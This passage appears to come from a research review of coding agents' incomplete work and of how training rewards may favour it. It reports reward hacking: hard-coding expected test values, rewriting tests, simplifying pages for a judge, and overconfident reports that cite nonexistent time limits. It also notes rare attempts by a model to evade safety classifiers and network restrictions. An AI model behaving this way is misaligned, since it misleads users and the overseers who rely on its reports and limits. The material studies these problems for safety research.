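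Qwen's repair also passed the additional official tests that Gao had selected, so running more of the project's tests would not necessarily have exposed the problem. Running more tests might have helped in another of Gao's examples, a repair to pytest, where Qwen and Devstral made the same mistake. After their change, a search for warnings of a general kind no longer found the more specific ones. The change passed the two tests it had to satisfy but failed the project's wider tests.

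The flush example is one repair to one issue, though Qwen produced it in two separate runs. Devstral, also a small model, repaired the same issue properly, and Gao did not test the large commercial models. Gao chose tasks in which the edited code and the tests were likely to interact awkwardly, so the study does not indicate how often this happens. The experiment records are not yet public.

### How well agents test their own work

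People wrote the weak flush test, but agents also write tests. A developer who receives a new feature with a page of passing tests may well take them as evidence that the feature is finished. Findings on how good these tests are seem to conflict, partly because each study measures something different.

In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) looked for mocks, which replace a real part of a program during a test. A test of the export might replace the shop's database with a mock that instantly returns three orders. This makes the test fast and repeatable, but it can't reveal that the real database takes too long to return 50,000. Among commits from 2025 in 2,168 projects, 36% of agents' test commits added mocks, compared with 26% of other test commits. Agents also changed tests more often, in 23% of their commits compared with 13% of other commits.

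Despite its title, the study counts mocks and does not judge whether a test has too many. It finds them by searching the code for words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake". A manual check of 100 detections found 94 correct, but the search would miss a stand-in named `TestClock`, so if people use such names more often than agents do, naming explains part of the difference. A commit counts if it adds at least one mock, however many tests it contains. The ten-point difference suggests that agents' tests may be more detached from the real program, but it doesn't show that those tests miss more faults.

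A more direct measure is whether the tests run the code that the agent has just written. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, examined 4,882 pull requests by five agents. About half of those that changed the program's code (50.4%) left the tests untouched. For merged requests that changed both, the researchers ran the project's tests twice, once with the agent's changes to the tests and once without, and compared the results:

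diff coverage = new lines that the tests run ÷ all new lines that can run

Suppose the export adds 40 such lines. If the shop's old tests run 10 of them and the agent's tests bring the total to 30, diff coverage rises from 25% to 75%, a gain of 50 percentage points.

On average, agents' tests raised diff coverage from 70.5% to 86.1% in Java projects and from 24.8% to 34.5% in Python projects. But coverage rose in only 23 of 64 Java requests (35.9%) and 136 of 605 Python requests (22.5%).

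The Java figure looks worse than it is because existing tests already covered every new line in 42.2% of the requests, leaving no coverage to gain. If that percentage refers to all 64 requests, as the arithmetic suggests, 23 of the 37 with room to improve did so. Among the Java requests that added features, 14 of 17 improved, and coverage rose from 39.7% to 87.0%. Existing full coverage explains little of the Python result, because few requests started with it. Of the Python requests without a gain, 74.8% had added tests that ran none of the new lines the old tests had missed.

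Error-handling code was tested least. Tests missed 86.0% of the new lines in Java's error-handling blocks and 81.0% in Python's. The Java figure comes from only 43 lines, and in Python the tests also missed 63.1% of simple assignments, so error handling there is only somewhat worse than the rest. Still, these lines determine whether a customer gets a useful message when an export fails. The study has no human pull requests for comparison, and people may neglect the same lines.

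*Testing with Coding Agents* compares merged pull requests made with and without agents, using 114,134 requests from 391 Java projects. The comparison is within each project and adjusts for the size of the request. The odds that a request changed test code were 1.65 times as high when an agent had taken part. If requests without agents changed tests half the time, for example, those with agents would do so 62% of the time. Requests with agents were more likely to add tests but less likely to modify or delete old ones. Their new tests more often contained an explicit check that can fail, without which a test shows only that the code doesn't crash. In the 95 projects that the researchers could build, they found no difference in how much of the changed code the tests ran.

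The lack of a measured difference weakens the case that low coverage gains are peculiar to agents, but it doesn't prove that there is no difference. Developers had worked on these requests alongside the agents, and since all of the requests were merged, reviewers may also have asked for missing tests. One exception was requests that changed only tests, where agents' tests ran 11.1 percentage points less of the classes (units of code) they exercised, but only 11 projects had such requests from both groups.

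The strongest results for agents come from *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?* (Pasternak, Langley and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers took 240 open-source projects in Python, C++ and Rust, removed the human tests, and told three agents to write new ones. They scored the new tests in several ways besides the share of lines that run. For the mutation score, they planted up to 120 small faults in each project, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, and counted how many made a test fail. They also replaced every function with one that does nothing, to find tests that passed without checking anything. A language model, Kimi K3, listed important edge cases for each project and judged which of them the tests included.

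| Average per project | Claude Code, Opus 5 | Cursor, Grok 4.6 | Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | Human tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code run | 92.6% | 91.3% | 87.3% | 76.2% |
| Planted faults caught | 81.8% | 77.6% | 72.4% | 62.5% |
| Edge cases included | 88.5% | 84.1% | 71.8% | 46.1% |
| Tests that check nothing | 13.5% | 12.3% | 8.1% | 10.7% |

All three agents did better than the human tests on the first three measures. The edge-case scores, unlike the planted-fault scores, may favour the agents, because a language model wrote the list of edge cases and could have picked ones that other language models tend to think of.

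The agents' lead over human-written tests shrank as projects grew. In projects with 5,000 to 10,000 lines of code, Codex caught about as many faults as the human tests did. Pasternak and colleagues attribute much of the agents' advantage to the number of tests they wrote, and Claude Code typically wrote over seven times as many as people had. But quantity doesn't explain Codex's results. In projects of up to 1,000 lines, Codex wrote an average of 32 tests and caught 83.7% of the faults, while people wrote an average of 37 and caught 67.4%.

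Current agents can write good tests when told to, but they may not do so unprompted. Half of the requests in Dipongkor and colleagues' study came without tests. The agents that were told to write tests also had an easier job than an agent checking its own feature, because they were testing finished programs that people had written. Their scores are a poor guide to missing behaviour. If the export has no code for commas, the tests can't lose points for failing to run that code or for missing a fault planted in it. A single test with three plain orders could run nearly every line of a thin export. A test with a comma in a product name would fail and expose the gap, but the researchers would have discarded it because they kept only tests that passed on the existing code.

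An agent can even write tests that require a program to behave wrongly. Pasternak and colleagues read the records of 675 runs in which Codex wrote tests. In 11.1% of them the agent kept tests with unsound expectations, and in some of these it had recognised the program's behaviour as wrong but still wrote a test that required it. In 55.7% of the runs, the agent ran its tests, repaired them until they passed, and stopped without measuring which lines they had missed.

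## Why training may reward shallow work

An agent that stops as soon as the tests pass behaves as if passing them were the whole task. In reinforcement learning it often is the whole task, because nothing else affects the reward. This suggests an explanation of shallow completion with four premises:

1. In training, the model's reward comes from a verifier.
2. The verifier checks less than a person making the request would want.
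3. Training favours whatever satisfies the verifier at the least cost.
4. The habit carries over to requests from real users.

If all four claims are true, a trained agent will write a CSV export that does what a verifier would probably have checked, and little more. The claim about cost is the most open to dispute, and the claim about real use has the weakest evidence.

### What the verifier checks

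During training, a verifier supplies the reward, and for work on whole projects the verifier is usually a hidden test suite. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) points out that training then reinforces anything that earns the reward, whether or not it is a real solution.

Some verifiers use rubrics instead of test suites, and different verifiers reward different work. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares test results with scores from rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria that a judging model applies. The two agreed on which of two attempts was better only about 60–65% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Some disagreement was inevitable because the judging model scored unfinished attempts, but a model could still learn different habits from the two rewards.

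There is also good evidence that verifiers check less than people want. According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team that develops Alibaba's Qwen models, unit tests "cover only a thin layer of intent". A task description extracted from a pull request leaves out anything the project's maintainers wanted that exists only in private discussions or in the project's habits. People also find it hard to list their expectations in advance. The shop's developer may think of refunds only when the accountant complains that the export counts them as sales. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review of research on tests written by models, adds that a reward for one property of code, such as running without errors, doesn't mean that another, such as ease of maintenance, has improved.

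Some tests check functionality that isn't in the task description, as OpenAI found in its audit of SWE-bench Verified. If such tests were used as a training reward, they would penalize a model for implementing only what is described. The Qwen team filters out training tasks whose tests don't match the instructions. This makes the reward more reliable, but it may also remove some of the pressure to do more than was requested.

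### When leaving something out pays

Whether training favours shallow work depends on how well the model can predict the tests. The CSV export example illustrates this with invented numbers.

Suppose a hidden test suite checks six of the export's twenty behaviours, and the reward is 1 if all six work and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the model has had enough practice on similar tasks to predict which six: the five that the shallow version already has, plus commas in product names. The other 14 behaviours can't earn anything, but they can do damage. If the agent adds a currency to each amount, for example, the file contains "25.00 EUR" where a test expects exactly "25.00". If each of the 14 has an independent 1% chance of breaking a tested behaviour, the chances of passing are:

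complete version: 0.99¹⁴ = 87%

thin version, with only the six tested behaviours: 100%

Over many such tasks, training would push the model towards the thin version. If the risk were 0.1% per behaviour, the complete version would pass 98.6% of the time and the push would be much weaker.

Now suppose that the six tested behaviours are a fresh random draw for every task, so the model can't predict them. To keep the calculation simple, ignore the small risk of breakage. A version that lacks one behaviour passes only if that behaviour is not among the six:

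one behaviour missing: 14/20 = 70%

three behaviours missing: 14/20 × 13/19 × 12/18 = 32%

A version with only five behaviours never passes. Here the model does best by building all twenty, even though each addition carries a 1% risk. In general, leaving out a behaviour improves the chance of passing only if the chance that a test covers it is smaller than the chance that adding it breaks something a test covers.

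Partial credit doesn't change which choice is better. *ASTOR* (2026), a method for training one model on several coding tasks, bases the reward for writing code on the share of tests passed. With six random tests, leaving out one behaviour would reduce the reward by 5% on average instead of 30%, and a broken behaviour would reduce it by a sixth instead of eliminating it. Both losses therefore shrink by the same factor.

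The argument therefore depends on test coverage being predictable, and it is strongest for qualities that tests never check. In the export example, these include the progress sign, a helpful error message, and the decision to reuse the shop's existing CSV code. Edge cases are harder to predict, since only some test writers will think of a customer without orders. METR's first review fits this pattern. Most of the pull requests that passed the hidden tests lacked adequate tests and documentation of their own, which the hidden tests could not check.

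The 1% risk is also an assumption, but this kind of damage does happen. In SlopCodeBench, GPT-5.5 sometimes completed a new feature but broke an older one, though the results don't include a rate for this.

Work that takes little effort can still be thorough. If the shop's existing export code already handles commas, foreign scripts and formulas, an agent that reuses it does less work than one that writes a new version, and delivers a better feature.

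### Ties, length penalties and context limits

If the complete and thin versions both always pass the verifier, the reward favors neither. Many training methods compare several attempts at the same task and reinforce those that score above the group's average. Suppose eight attempts at the export all pass, five of them thin and three complete. None scores above average, so training on them doesn't change the model. A model that already wrote mostly thin exports would continue to do so, but the reward would not have created that tendency.

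If shallow and thorough work earn the same reward, some other factor must lead training to favor shallow work. That factor may be the risk of breaking something, and Greenblatt suggests two other possibilities in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*.

Developers can use a length penalty, a small deduction for long attempts, to keep a model from wasting computation. Suppose the penalty is 0.001 per thousand tokens, and the thin export takes 20,000 tokens and the complete one 60,000. Their rewards fall from 1 to 0.98 and 0.94, which puts every thin attempt above average. GRPO, a common training method, normally divides the differences in reward by their spread within the group. When all eight attempts pass, their rewards differ only because of length, so even a tiny penalty can become a strong signal to write less.

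The context limit may also reward shallow work. In training, a harness may cut off an attempt that fills the model's context window, or may summarise the earlier part badly. An agent that runs out of context while handling time zones gets no reward, while one that stopped after the button worked gets full reward. Training under such limits would teach a model to finish early whenever it has used a lot of context.

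Greenblatt offers these mechanisms as guesses based on behaviour, since he could not inspect how Anthropic trained the models. A learned aversion to the context limit would explain why Opus 4.5 often finished just before it ran out of context. The problem was less severe in Opus 4.6, but that model began to stop early at roughly 500,000 to 700,000 tokens, well short of its limit of a million. A simple aversion to the limit explains this less well, unless the model had learned the habit under shorter limits. Greenblatt also found that both models' excuses often cited time constraints that did not exist, and that agents used any budget he gave them as an excuse to exit. This would be expected if the models had learned that finishing early is rewarded, but it could also come from taking a budget at face value.

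### Work that is hard to grade

So far the verifier has been a test suite, which catches a missing behaviour only if a test covers it. Greenblatt's main hypothesis is about work that tests can't easily grade, such as research projects and large, loosely specified tasks. He tentatively guesses that training on such tasks rewarded models for skipping the parts where they might fail visibly and not saying so.

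The export can illustrate why a grader might have this effect, again with invented numbers. Suppose a judging model reads the code and the final report. It notices 90% of visible failures, such as an export that tries to support 50,000 orders and times out. It notices only 20% of silent omissions, and it always notices an omission that the report admits. It deducts the same amount for each problem it notices. If the agent has a 70% chance of getting large accounts to work, its choices are:

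| What the agent does about large accounts | Chance of a deduction |
|---|---|
| Tries to support them | 30% × 90% = 27% |
| Leaves them out and doesn't mention it | 20% |
| Leaves them out and admits it | 100% |

Silent omission is the best choice whenever the agent's chance of success is below about 78%. This happens simply because the grader detects failures more easily than missing work. The grader doesn't reward dishonesty itself, and the agent need not intend to deceive. If the grader deducted less for admitted gaps than for hidden ones, the ranking could change.

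The hypothesis accounts for both the omissions and the confident reports that Greenblatt saw. But he formed the hypothesis to explain them, so they can't be an independent test of it.

Greenblatt gives a similar explanation for the models' reluctance to test their work from end to end. If test failures were associated with low rewards in training, a model may have learned to prefer narrow tests that it was confident of passing. In the refactoring that Opus 4.5 left half done, the existing tests still used the old functions. Greenblatt suggests that training had punished the model both for editing tests, which is a common way to cheat, and for making them fail. Leaving the old code in use avoided both penalties, which would help explain why the model didn't finish the job.

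Comparing different companies' models could test the idea. Greenblatt suspects that Anthropic trained Opus 4.5 and 4.6 relatively more on tasks that are hard to grade, and that this made them better at such tasks but also more likely to game their graders. People told him that OpenAI's Codex was less sloppy and oversold its work less, but was also less competent on loosely specified tasks. Both differences fit his suspicion, but the comparison rests on hearsay, and the companies' models differ in many other ways. Greenblatt is also not sure that better grading on the current training tasks would remove the problem.

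### What developers have found in training

Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) reports that the model sometimes returned the exact values that tests expected, or changed the tests to match its output. Anthropic traces this behavior to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. The model usually tried several general solutions first and wrote special cases only after repeated failures, for example when it could not fit edge cases into a general solution. It often labelled the special case in a comment. The behavior was rare in normal use and did not show up in user testing, but automatic classifiers found it in training transcripts.

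This is cheating rather than shallow completion, because the model targeted a particular test. But the result can be much the same for a user. If the shop's test includes one product name with a comma, and the agent writes code that handles only that product, every other product with a comma in its name still breaks the file.

Anthropic reduced the habit in later models but did not eliminate it. Average hard-coding was 67% lower in Claude Opus 4 and 69% lower in Claude Sonnet 4 than in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to a passage from their system card in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025). Greenblatt cites a rate of about 20% for Mythos Preview on tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, even when the model was clearly instructed not to cheat. In 2026, after its models had attacked outside systems, Anthropic said it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments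 that "incentivize misaligned behaviors". It also said that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

Other developers have seen models pass training tasks by taking shortcuts. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models retrieved the human fix from a project's history or copied the missing function from a leftover build folder. This supports the claim that training rewards shortcuts, but not the claim that shortcuts produce thin features, because a fix copied from the original developers handles whatever edge cases they had thought of.

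The closest match to shallow completion comes from models that learn to write tests. In *CVeDRL* (2026), the reward rose in proportion to coverage, the share of code that the tests ran. The model came to favour "happy-path" cases, where everything goes as expected, and overlooked many boundary conditions. The researchers attribute this to the small extra reward for reaching the last unusual parts of a program. For example, if a program exports a customer's orders, a test with three ordinary orders may run most of the code, while a test for an account with no orders might add a single line. *Ockhamareto* (2026) gives coverage no weight in its reward because a model can run a line with a test that checks only that the result is not empty.

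*The Verification Horizon* reports evidence against a simple version of the argument. An automatic review flagged 30% of one Qwen model's attempts at its training tasks as overfitted to visible tests. Those attempts passed 51.6% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all the model's attempts. If overfitting were an easy way to earn reward, they should have passed more often than average. Attempts that retrieved an existing solution did, at 72.3%.

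This comparison may be misleading because it combines easy and hard tasks. If the Qwen model fits its code to visible tests mainly when it is struggling, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, overfitted attempts will fail more often overall, even if overfitting makes the model more likely to pass each hard task. Training usually compares attempts at the same task, so it would be more informative to compare the pass rates of attempts with and without overfitting on the same tasks.

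The second finding, from a deliberately simple experiment in *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), is that models trained with a loophole available don't always learn to exploit it. The model has to combine some numbers to reach a target. It gets one file with the puzzle and another with the test, and can edit both. The reward depends on whether the test passes, so the model can cheat by rewriting the test. The researchers trained eight small open models this way, without showing them any solutions first. Only two learned to cheat, while the other six got better at the puzzle.

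One of the two, Qwen2.5-3B, ended up cheating in about 60% of its attempts. It changed the target to a number it could reach and left the test unchanged. This is closer to shallow completion than most cheating is, because the model solved an easier problem and presented it as the original.

### From training to real use

There is good evidence that cheating can carry over from one coding task to another. Khalifa and colleagues took three models that had learned on number puzzles and gave them ordinary programming problems from HumanEval, a standard benchmark, with up to three visible tests each. They then used a judging model to find which of the solutions that passed the visible tests had stored the expected answers. This share rose from 4% before any of the training to 41% after it for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B. The models had cheated on the puzzles by rewriting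 the test, but here they memorised its answers, so they seem to have learned something more general than one trick.

These figures don't measure shallow completion, because the researchers excluded solutions that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones through ordinary errors or "incomplete generalization". An export that works for three orders but crashes when there are none would fall into the excluded group.

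*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on coding tasks that allowed cheating, then gave it new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so the model could pass only by cheating. Some versions had first gone through character training, which teaches a model to act on a set of values, but this did not prevent reward hacking on the new tasks. Greenblatt likewise believes that character training has not overcome the problems he describes.

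In all these experiments, the new tasks also had tests. That may matter, because a shop's developer who asks for an export button usually supplies no tests. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained a large model on 80 environments they knew were open to reward hacking. The model later took seriously harmful actions to get a high score when an evaluation had a grader, but it appeared well behaved when there was no clear grader.

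If shallow completion worked in the same way, it would be common where something visibly scores the work and rare in ordinary requests. Greenblatt saw the reverse, with unfinished work mostly on tasks that a program could not easily check. Both results could be true if a model treats the person who reads its report as a kind of grader. The check marks and long lists of achievements in Opus 4.5's reports would then be attempts to satisfy that grader. Alternatively, the cheating and the omissions may have different causes. In the building-to-the-test experiment, even agents without access to the tests left out dozens of behaviours, so incomplete work does not require a visible test suite.

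None of this evidence shows whether omissions that appear in training persist when the model is used. A direct experiment would train two copies of a model on the same requests, grading one with tests of only the case shown in the request and the other with broad, varied tests. Researchers would then give both copies new requests without tests and count the behaviours missing from their code.

### Other explanations

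Models could implement features shallowly for reasons that have little to do with rewards. If rewards are the cause, omissions should be concentrated in behaviour that verifiers seldom check. Four other explanations make predictions that the reward explanation does not.

| Explanation | What it predicts about the export |
|---|---|
| Habits learned from public code | The model left out the same behaviours before reinforcement learning, and they are the ones that published examples leave out, including some that tests often check |
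| Missing knowledge of the project and its users | The model handles commas but breaks a rule that only the accountant knows. Telling it the rule solves the problem, and a skilled newcomer makes the same mistake |
| A vague request | If the request lists all twenty behaviours, the same model delivers all twenty |
| Limited skill on long tasks | Failures increase with the size of the job, affect tested and untested behaviour alike, and persist when the developer asks for the missing part |

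Language models may learn shallow work from the large amounts of public code they train on before reinforcement learning begins. A tutorial on CSV files, for example, doesn't need to handle 50,000 orders or support a screen reader. The "add logic here" comments of 2023 fit this explanation better than a test-based reward, because code with missing logic would normally fail a test and earn no reward. A length penalty or a lenient human grader could still have encouraged these comments.

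*Countdown-Code* shows that training examples can make a model more likely to exploit a faulty reward. Khalifa and colleagues first trained their models on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which about 1.2% cheated. They then applied the same faulty reward as before. Several models that had not learned to cheat from that reward alone now did, and Qwen2.5-7B cheated in 96% of its final attempts. When the researchers removed the cheating examples and retrained that model with the same reward, cheating stayed close to zero. Thin features are probably much more common in public code than cheating was in this dataset. If the same process applies to them, reinforcement learning could amplify a habit that models first learned from examples.

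Missing knowledge is a good explanation for some omissions. The failures Anthropic reported for Opus 4.8 included incomplete solutions based on wrong assumptions. An agent that assumes the shop sells only in euros will leave out the currency no matter how hard it tries. Zvi, however, attributes the listed failures to choice, writing that Claude "could do the thing, it simply decided not to". Missing knowledge is a much less convincing explanation for commas, which need no inside information, or for the flaw in Greenblatt's dataset, which the model pointed out as soon as he asked.

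Vague requests can't be the whole explanation, because agents also leave out things they were told to do. The agents in Multi-step SWE did this even though they had detailed official material to work from. Similarly, in the refactoring, Opus 4.5 left out steps it had written into its own plan. But vagueness could explain much of the gap for a short request such as the export button. An experiment that gave some agents the short request and others the full list of twenty behaviours would show how much.

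Limited skill is the alternative explanation that is hardest to separate from rewards, because the difficult parts of a task are often also the hardest to check, and an agent would skip them in either case. If rewards are responsible, the agent should persist with difficult work that is well tested and neglect easy work that nobody tests, whereas it should do the opposite if skill is the limit.

METR's first review supports the explanation that rewards are responsible. The function that handled compound emoji passed its thorough tests but had no documentation, which is surely easier to write than the function. A habit learned from public code would also explain the missing documentation. Neither limited skill nor a general tendency to save effort explains why models sometimes go too far to finish a task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports occasional attempts, in fewer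 than 0.01% of monitored completions, to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions to complete the user's task. A reward for finishing could produce both these attempts and the missing documentation.

Some failures, however, look like limits of skill. Agents in Multi-step SWE often passed the sample tests but failed hidden tests of the same behaviour, which a verifier could check. Newer models also finished more features in SlopCodeBench, as one would expect if older models had lacked the skill, though they left about as many half done as the older models did.

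The public-code and reward explanations differ most clearly in how they predict training will change a model. A developer could give the export request to the same model before and after reinforcement learning and record which of the twenty behaviours each version includes. If shallow completion comes from public code alone, the earlier version should leave out at least as much as the later one. If the reward creates it, the later version should be better at the behaviours that tests usually check but no better, or even worse, at progress signs, keyboard access and reuse of existing code.

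## What happens when the reward is changed

If training rewards teach models to leave things out, a different reward should change what they leave out. Alibaba's Qwen team tried several changes and published the results in June 2026 in *The Verification Horizon*. The team judges a verifier by three criteria:

- Scalability: the verifier is cheap enough to score the enormous number of attempts that training requires.
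- Faithfulness: its score reflects what the user wants, including the parts that are hard to check.
- Robustness: its score stays reliable for varied work, even while training pushes a model to raise it.

The team says most existing verifiers meet only two of the three requirements. A test suite for the CSV export can run on every attempt and is fairly hard to fool, but it checks only the behaviours that somebody wrote tests for. A judging model could look for all twenty behaviours, but a model in training may learn to score well without implementing them all. Experienced engineers would be faithful and robust judges, but they can't review every attempt.

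### Cleaner tasks and fewer shortcuts

One change kept tests as the reward but removed unsuitable training tasks. An agent explored each project, read the task description and the tests, and decided whether the description was clear and the tests matched it. In one of the team's examples of a bad task, the description is only "do-while loop", but the tests also require operators it never mentions. In another, the tests check for a misspelled message.

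An internal Qwen model did better on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro after training on the filtered tasks than after training on unfiltered ones, and about equally well on SWE-bench Verified. The filter removes tasks whose tests are too strict or too lenient. Lenient tests let incomplete solutions pass, so removing those tasks should encourage a model to implement everything in the description. But the team doesn't report how many tasks of each kind it removed, or whether the model's solutions were more complete. The gain on SWE-bench Pro is also hard to interpret, since OpenAI estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken.

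Another change penalised shortcuts. A monitor read the record of each training attempt and reduced the reward if the model had, for example, looked up an existing solution instead of working one out. A reviewing agent regularly searched new attempts for shortcuts missing from the monitor's list, and the team added them. The table gives averages over the three SWE-bench versions.

| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
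|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, no shortcut flagged | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests, shortcut flagged | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests, total (calculated) | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The total pass rate fell by almost eight points, so a developer who looked only at test results would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse. In training without the monitor, the pass rate could stay high while honest success collapsed. These results are strong evidence that changing the reward can change how a model works, but they are less convincing as a measure of honesty because the same monitor both penalised shortcuts and counted them. Any shortcut it missed counted as an honest success.

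The results don't show that the features the model wrote became more complete. The team's examples of monitored behaviour are all ways of finding an existing solution, which could be a complete one. The listed behaviour closest to shallow completion is overfitting to visible tests, which was associated with a lower pass rate in the team's data. The team doesn't report whether the monitor reduced this overfitting.

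### Judges that look at web pages

Tests are a poor reward for web pages, because a page can run without errors and still look bad or respond wrongly. The Qwen team therefore gave a judging model the page's code, some screenshots and a checklist. The checklists for 671 tasks averaged 25.9 items. About 38% of the items concerned functionality, 19% content and 9% ease of use, and the rest covered appearance, layout and technical quality. The judge's instructions forbid a high score for a partly implemented feature. In principle this rewards completeness much better than a test suite does, but an unstated requirement still counts only if it is on the checklist.

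The researchers compared the judge's scores with human ratings of pages by eight models. The judge ranked the models much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.81 or 0.905, depending on which model did the judging. Those figures correspond to agreement on 24 or 25 of the 28 pairs of models. But on 15,698 single comparisons between pages, the judge agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time, and the judging model with the better ranking agreed less often. Guessing between two pages would give 50%, so ties presumably count as disagreements or as a third outcome.

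Both results are possible because a judge's random mistakes cancel out over hundreds of pages, which also limits the harm they do in training. A consistent preference is more dangerous. Judges that only read code and looked at screenshots favored longer code, and when the team used them as the reward, models learned to write longer and longer code to raise their scores.

In response, the team built an interactive judge. A planning model lists clicks, key presses and other actions for testing the page, a browser carries them out, and a judging model scores recordings of the result against the checklist, with the code for reference. With this reward, test scores rose higher than with the static judges, and the code stayed about the same length. The team also used the judge to pick the best of four attempts at each request, then trained an unfinished version of Qwen3.7-Plus on the chosen attempts.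 The model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84, and its rating on an automatic benchmark rose from 1509 to 1545.

The human score is better evidence than the automatic one, because the automatic benchmark uses the same kind of judge as the training did. Both benchmarks are Alibaba's own, and neither shows whether people preferred the new pages because less was missing or because they looked better. The team also didn't train a comparison model on randomly chosen attempts, so part of the gain may come from extra training on web pages.

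### A judge that taught a model to simplify

In *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Microsoft (2026) tested an interactive judge separately from other changes to the reward. They trained a small Qwen model on requests for browser games. The judge was an agent that played each game for up to eight turns and scored it from 0 to 100. With this score as the only reward, the games worked better but looked much worse.

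| Reward | Ordinary web pages, accuracy | Games, function | Games, appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 48.8 | 56.1 | 81.5 |
| Interactive judge | 52.2 | 60.5 | 71.3 |
| Judge and comparison with a reference page | 56.8 | 58.2 | 82.3 |
| Both, plus extra credit for code that worked | 56.9 | 63.2 | 87.5 |

Wang and colleagues describe how the model could raise its reward by simplifying the page or leaving out features, as long as a few easily checked interactions still worked. Among these experiments, this is the clearest case of a reward making a model's work less complete, as the reward explanation predicts. Accuracy on ordinary web pages rose throughout, so that benchmark alone would not have revealed the problem.

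The repair was to compare each page with one that GPT-5.5 had made for the same request:

reward = (interaction score − visual shortfall) ÷ 100

Suppose a bare game scores 80 for interaction but falls 25 points short of the reference in appearance, while a fuller game scores 72 and has no shortfall. The judge's interaction score alone would rank the bare game higher. Subtracting the shortfall gives the bare game a reward of 0.55 and the fuller one 0.72. A page that looks better than the reference earns no bonus.

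The comparison restored the games' appearance but removed about half the gain in function. The researchers then gave extra credit to the parts of the code that had run during successful actions, and both scores rose. The evidence for omitted features is still indirect, because the published scores measure appearance and the researchers don't count the features missing from the simpler games. The reference comparison uses one screenshot of each page, so it can't detect a missing error message or a button that doesn't respond to the keyboard.

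The Qwen team reports no such loss with its own interactive judge. Its checklist may have protected features that an overall score did not, but the team published no separate scores for appearance and function that would reveal a trade-off. *CogEvol* (2026), which covers training on interactive teaching pages, similarly combines several checks. In its reward, 40% depends on appearance, 30% on content and 30% on what happens when a browser operates the controls. The content judge checks the page's code for the requested controls and ignores the model's own account of what it built.

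### Engineers' complaints as training data

*The Verification Horizon* also describes training on users' reactions, because the person who made a request can judge most faithfully whether it was met. The data came from conversations between senior engineers at the company and a coding assistant. A judging model labelled 535,737 rounds, each a user's message and the assistant's response. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the messages were neutral about the assistant's previous work, 20.0% were negative and 3.5% were positive. The model also sorted the complaints by reason.

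| Reason for the complaint | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty execution | 56.6% | A delete button does not appear on the page |
| Misunderstanding | 21.1% | The assistant renamed something but left its logic unchanged |
| Omission | 8.9% | Users cannot edit or delete students |
| Doing too much | 6.3% | The assistant wrote a new method although the engineer had written one for the purpose |
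| Inefficiency | 4.9% | An installation runs for almost half an hour without a response |
| Communication | 2.1% | The engineer can't easily copy the output |

On these figures, fewer than 2% of the engineers' later messages complained of an omission. The true share is probably higher, because when a complaint fitted several reasons, the judge had to choose faulty execution or misunderstanding over omission. The missing delete button could easily count as an omission. The rewritten method is much like the second CSV writer in the shop's code.

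A more serious limit is that engineers can complain only about what they notice, and half of the conversations ended within three rounds. If an engineer tries the thin export on three orders and moves on to the next job, the judge should label the reaction neutral, while an explicit "looks fine" would count as positive. The judge's instructions include a case like this, in which a user approves a function that can never stop running because it lacks an end condition. A separate label marks the approval as unreasonable so that developers can keep it out of the good examples.

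The team compared three ways of training on these conversations. The simplest imitated all the assistant's responses. The second gave slightly less weight to responses that drew complaints. The third, called Span-KTO, made responses that drew approval more likely and those that drew complaints less likely, and imitated the neutral ones. Span-KTO did best on all five benchmarks. Compared with simple imitation, it raised the score from 54.2% to 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.8% to 28.1% on an internal benchmark. Discarding the criticised responses made the model worse, presumably because a response with one fault still contains a lot of useful work.

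This experiment comes closest in the paper to measuring missing behaviour directly. A judging model scored attempts at SWE-bench Verified on the same six kinds of failure. Under its guidelines for omission, an agent gets a middling score if it checks only the case where everything goes as expected, and a low score if it misses obvious edge cases. On tasks that the models solved, Span-KTO improved the scores for all six kinds, but by only 0.5% to 6.8%. On unsolved tasks, the largest gains were in efficiency (34.5%) and communication (26.5%). Training on complaints thus seems to have made the model better to work with, but to have had at most a small effect on omissions in tasks it completed.

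### An agent that inspects whole projects

A complete program built from a written specification is the hardest work to verify and might need hundreds of tests. To evaluate such programs, the Qwen team used an agent that turns the specification into a checklist, examines the finished project, and scores it. The team developed the agent on 104 tasks whose projects already had test suites, so that they could compare the agent's scores with test results.

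The evaluating agent also cut corners. It often read the code without running it, or wrote a few simple tests that found nothing. It sometimes repaired the project before scoring it, or argued that a failed test didn't matter. With better instructions, it picked the best of up to four projects on 67.4% of tasks, up from 57.9%. Even more detailed instructions lowered the share to 59.6%.

With Claude Opus 4.7 as the evaluator, 139 projects scored at least 8, the mark for acceptable work, but they averaged only 0.615 on the original tests. The 30 projects that scored 10 averaged 0.721. A model trained to satisfy this evaluator could therefore earn full marks for programs that fail many of their tests.

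The effect on training was small. The team trained Qwen 3.6 Turbo on examples of finished projects and then scored it without network access.

| Training examples | Number | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.41 |
| Chosen at random | 9,139 | 21.61 |
| Scored 8 or more by the evaluator | 9,139 | 23.52 |
| All available | 19,050 | 24.75 |

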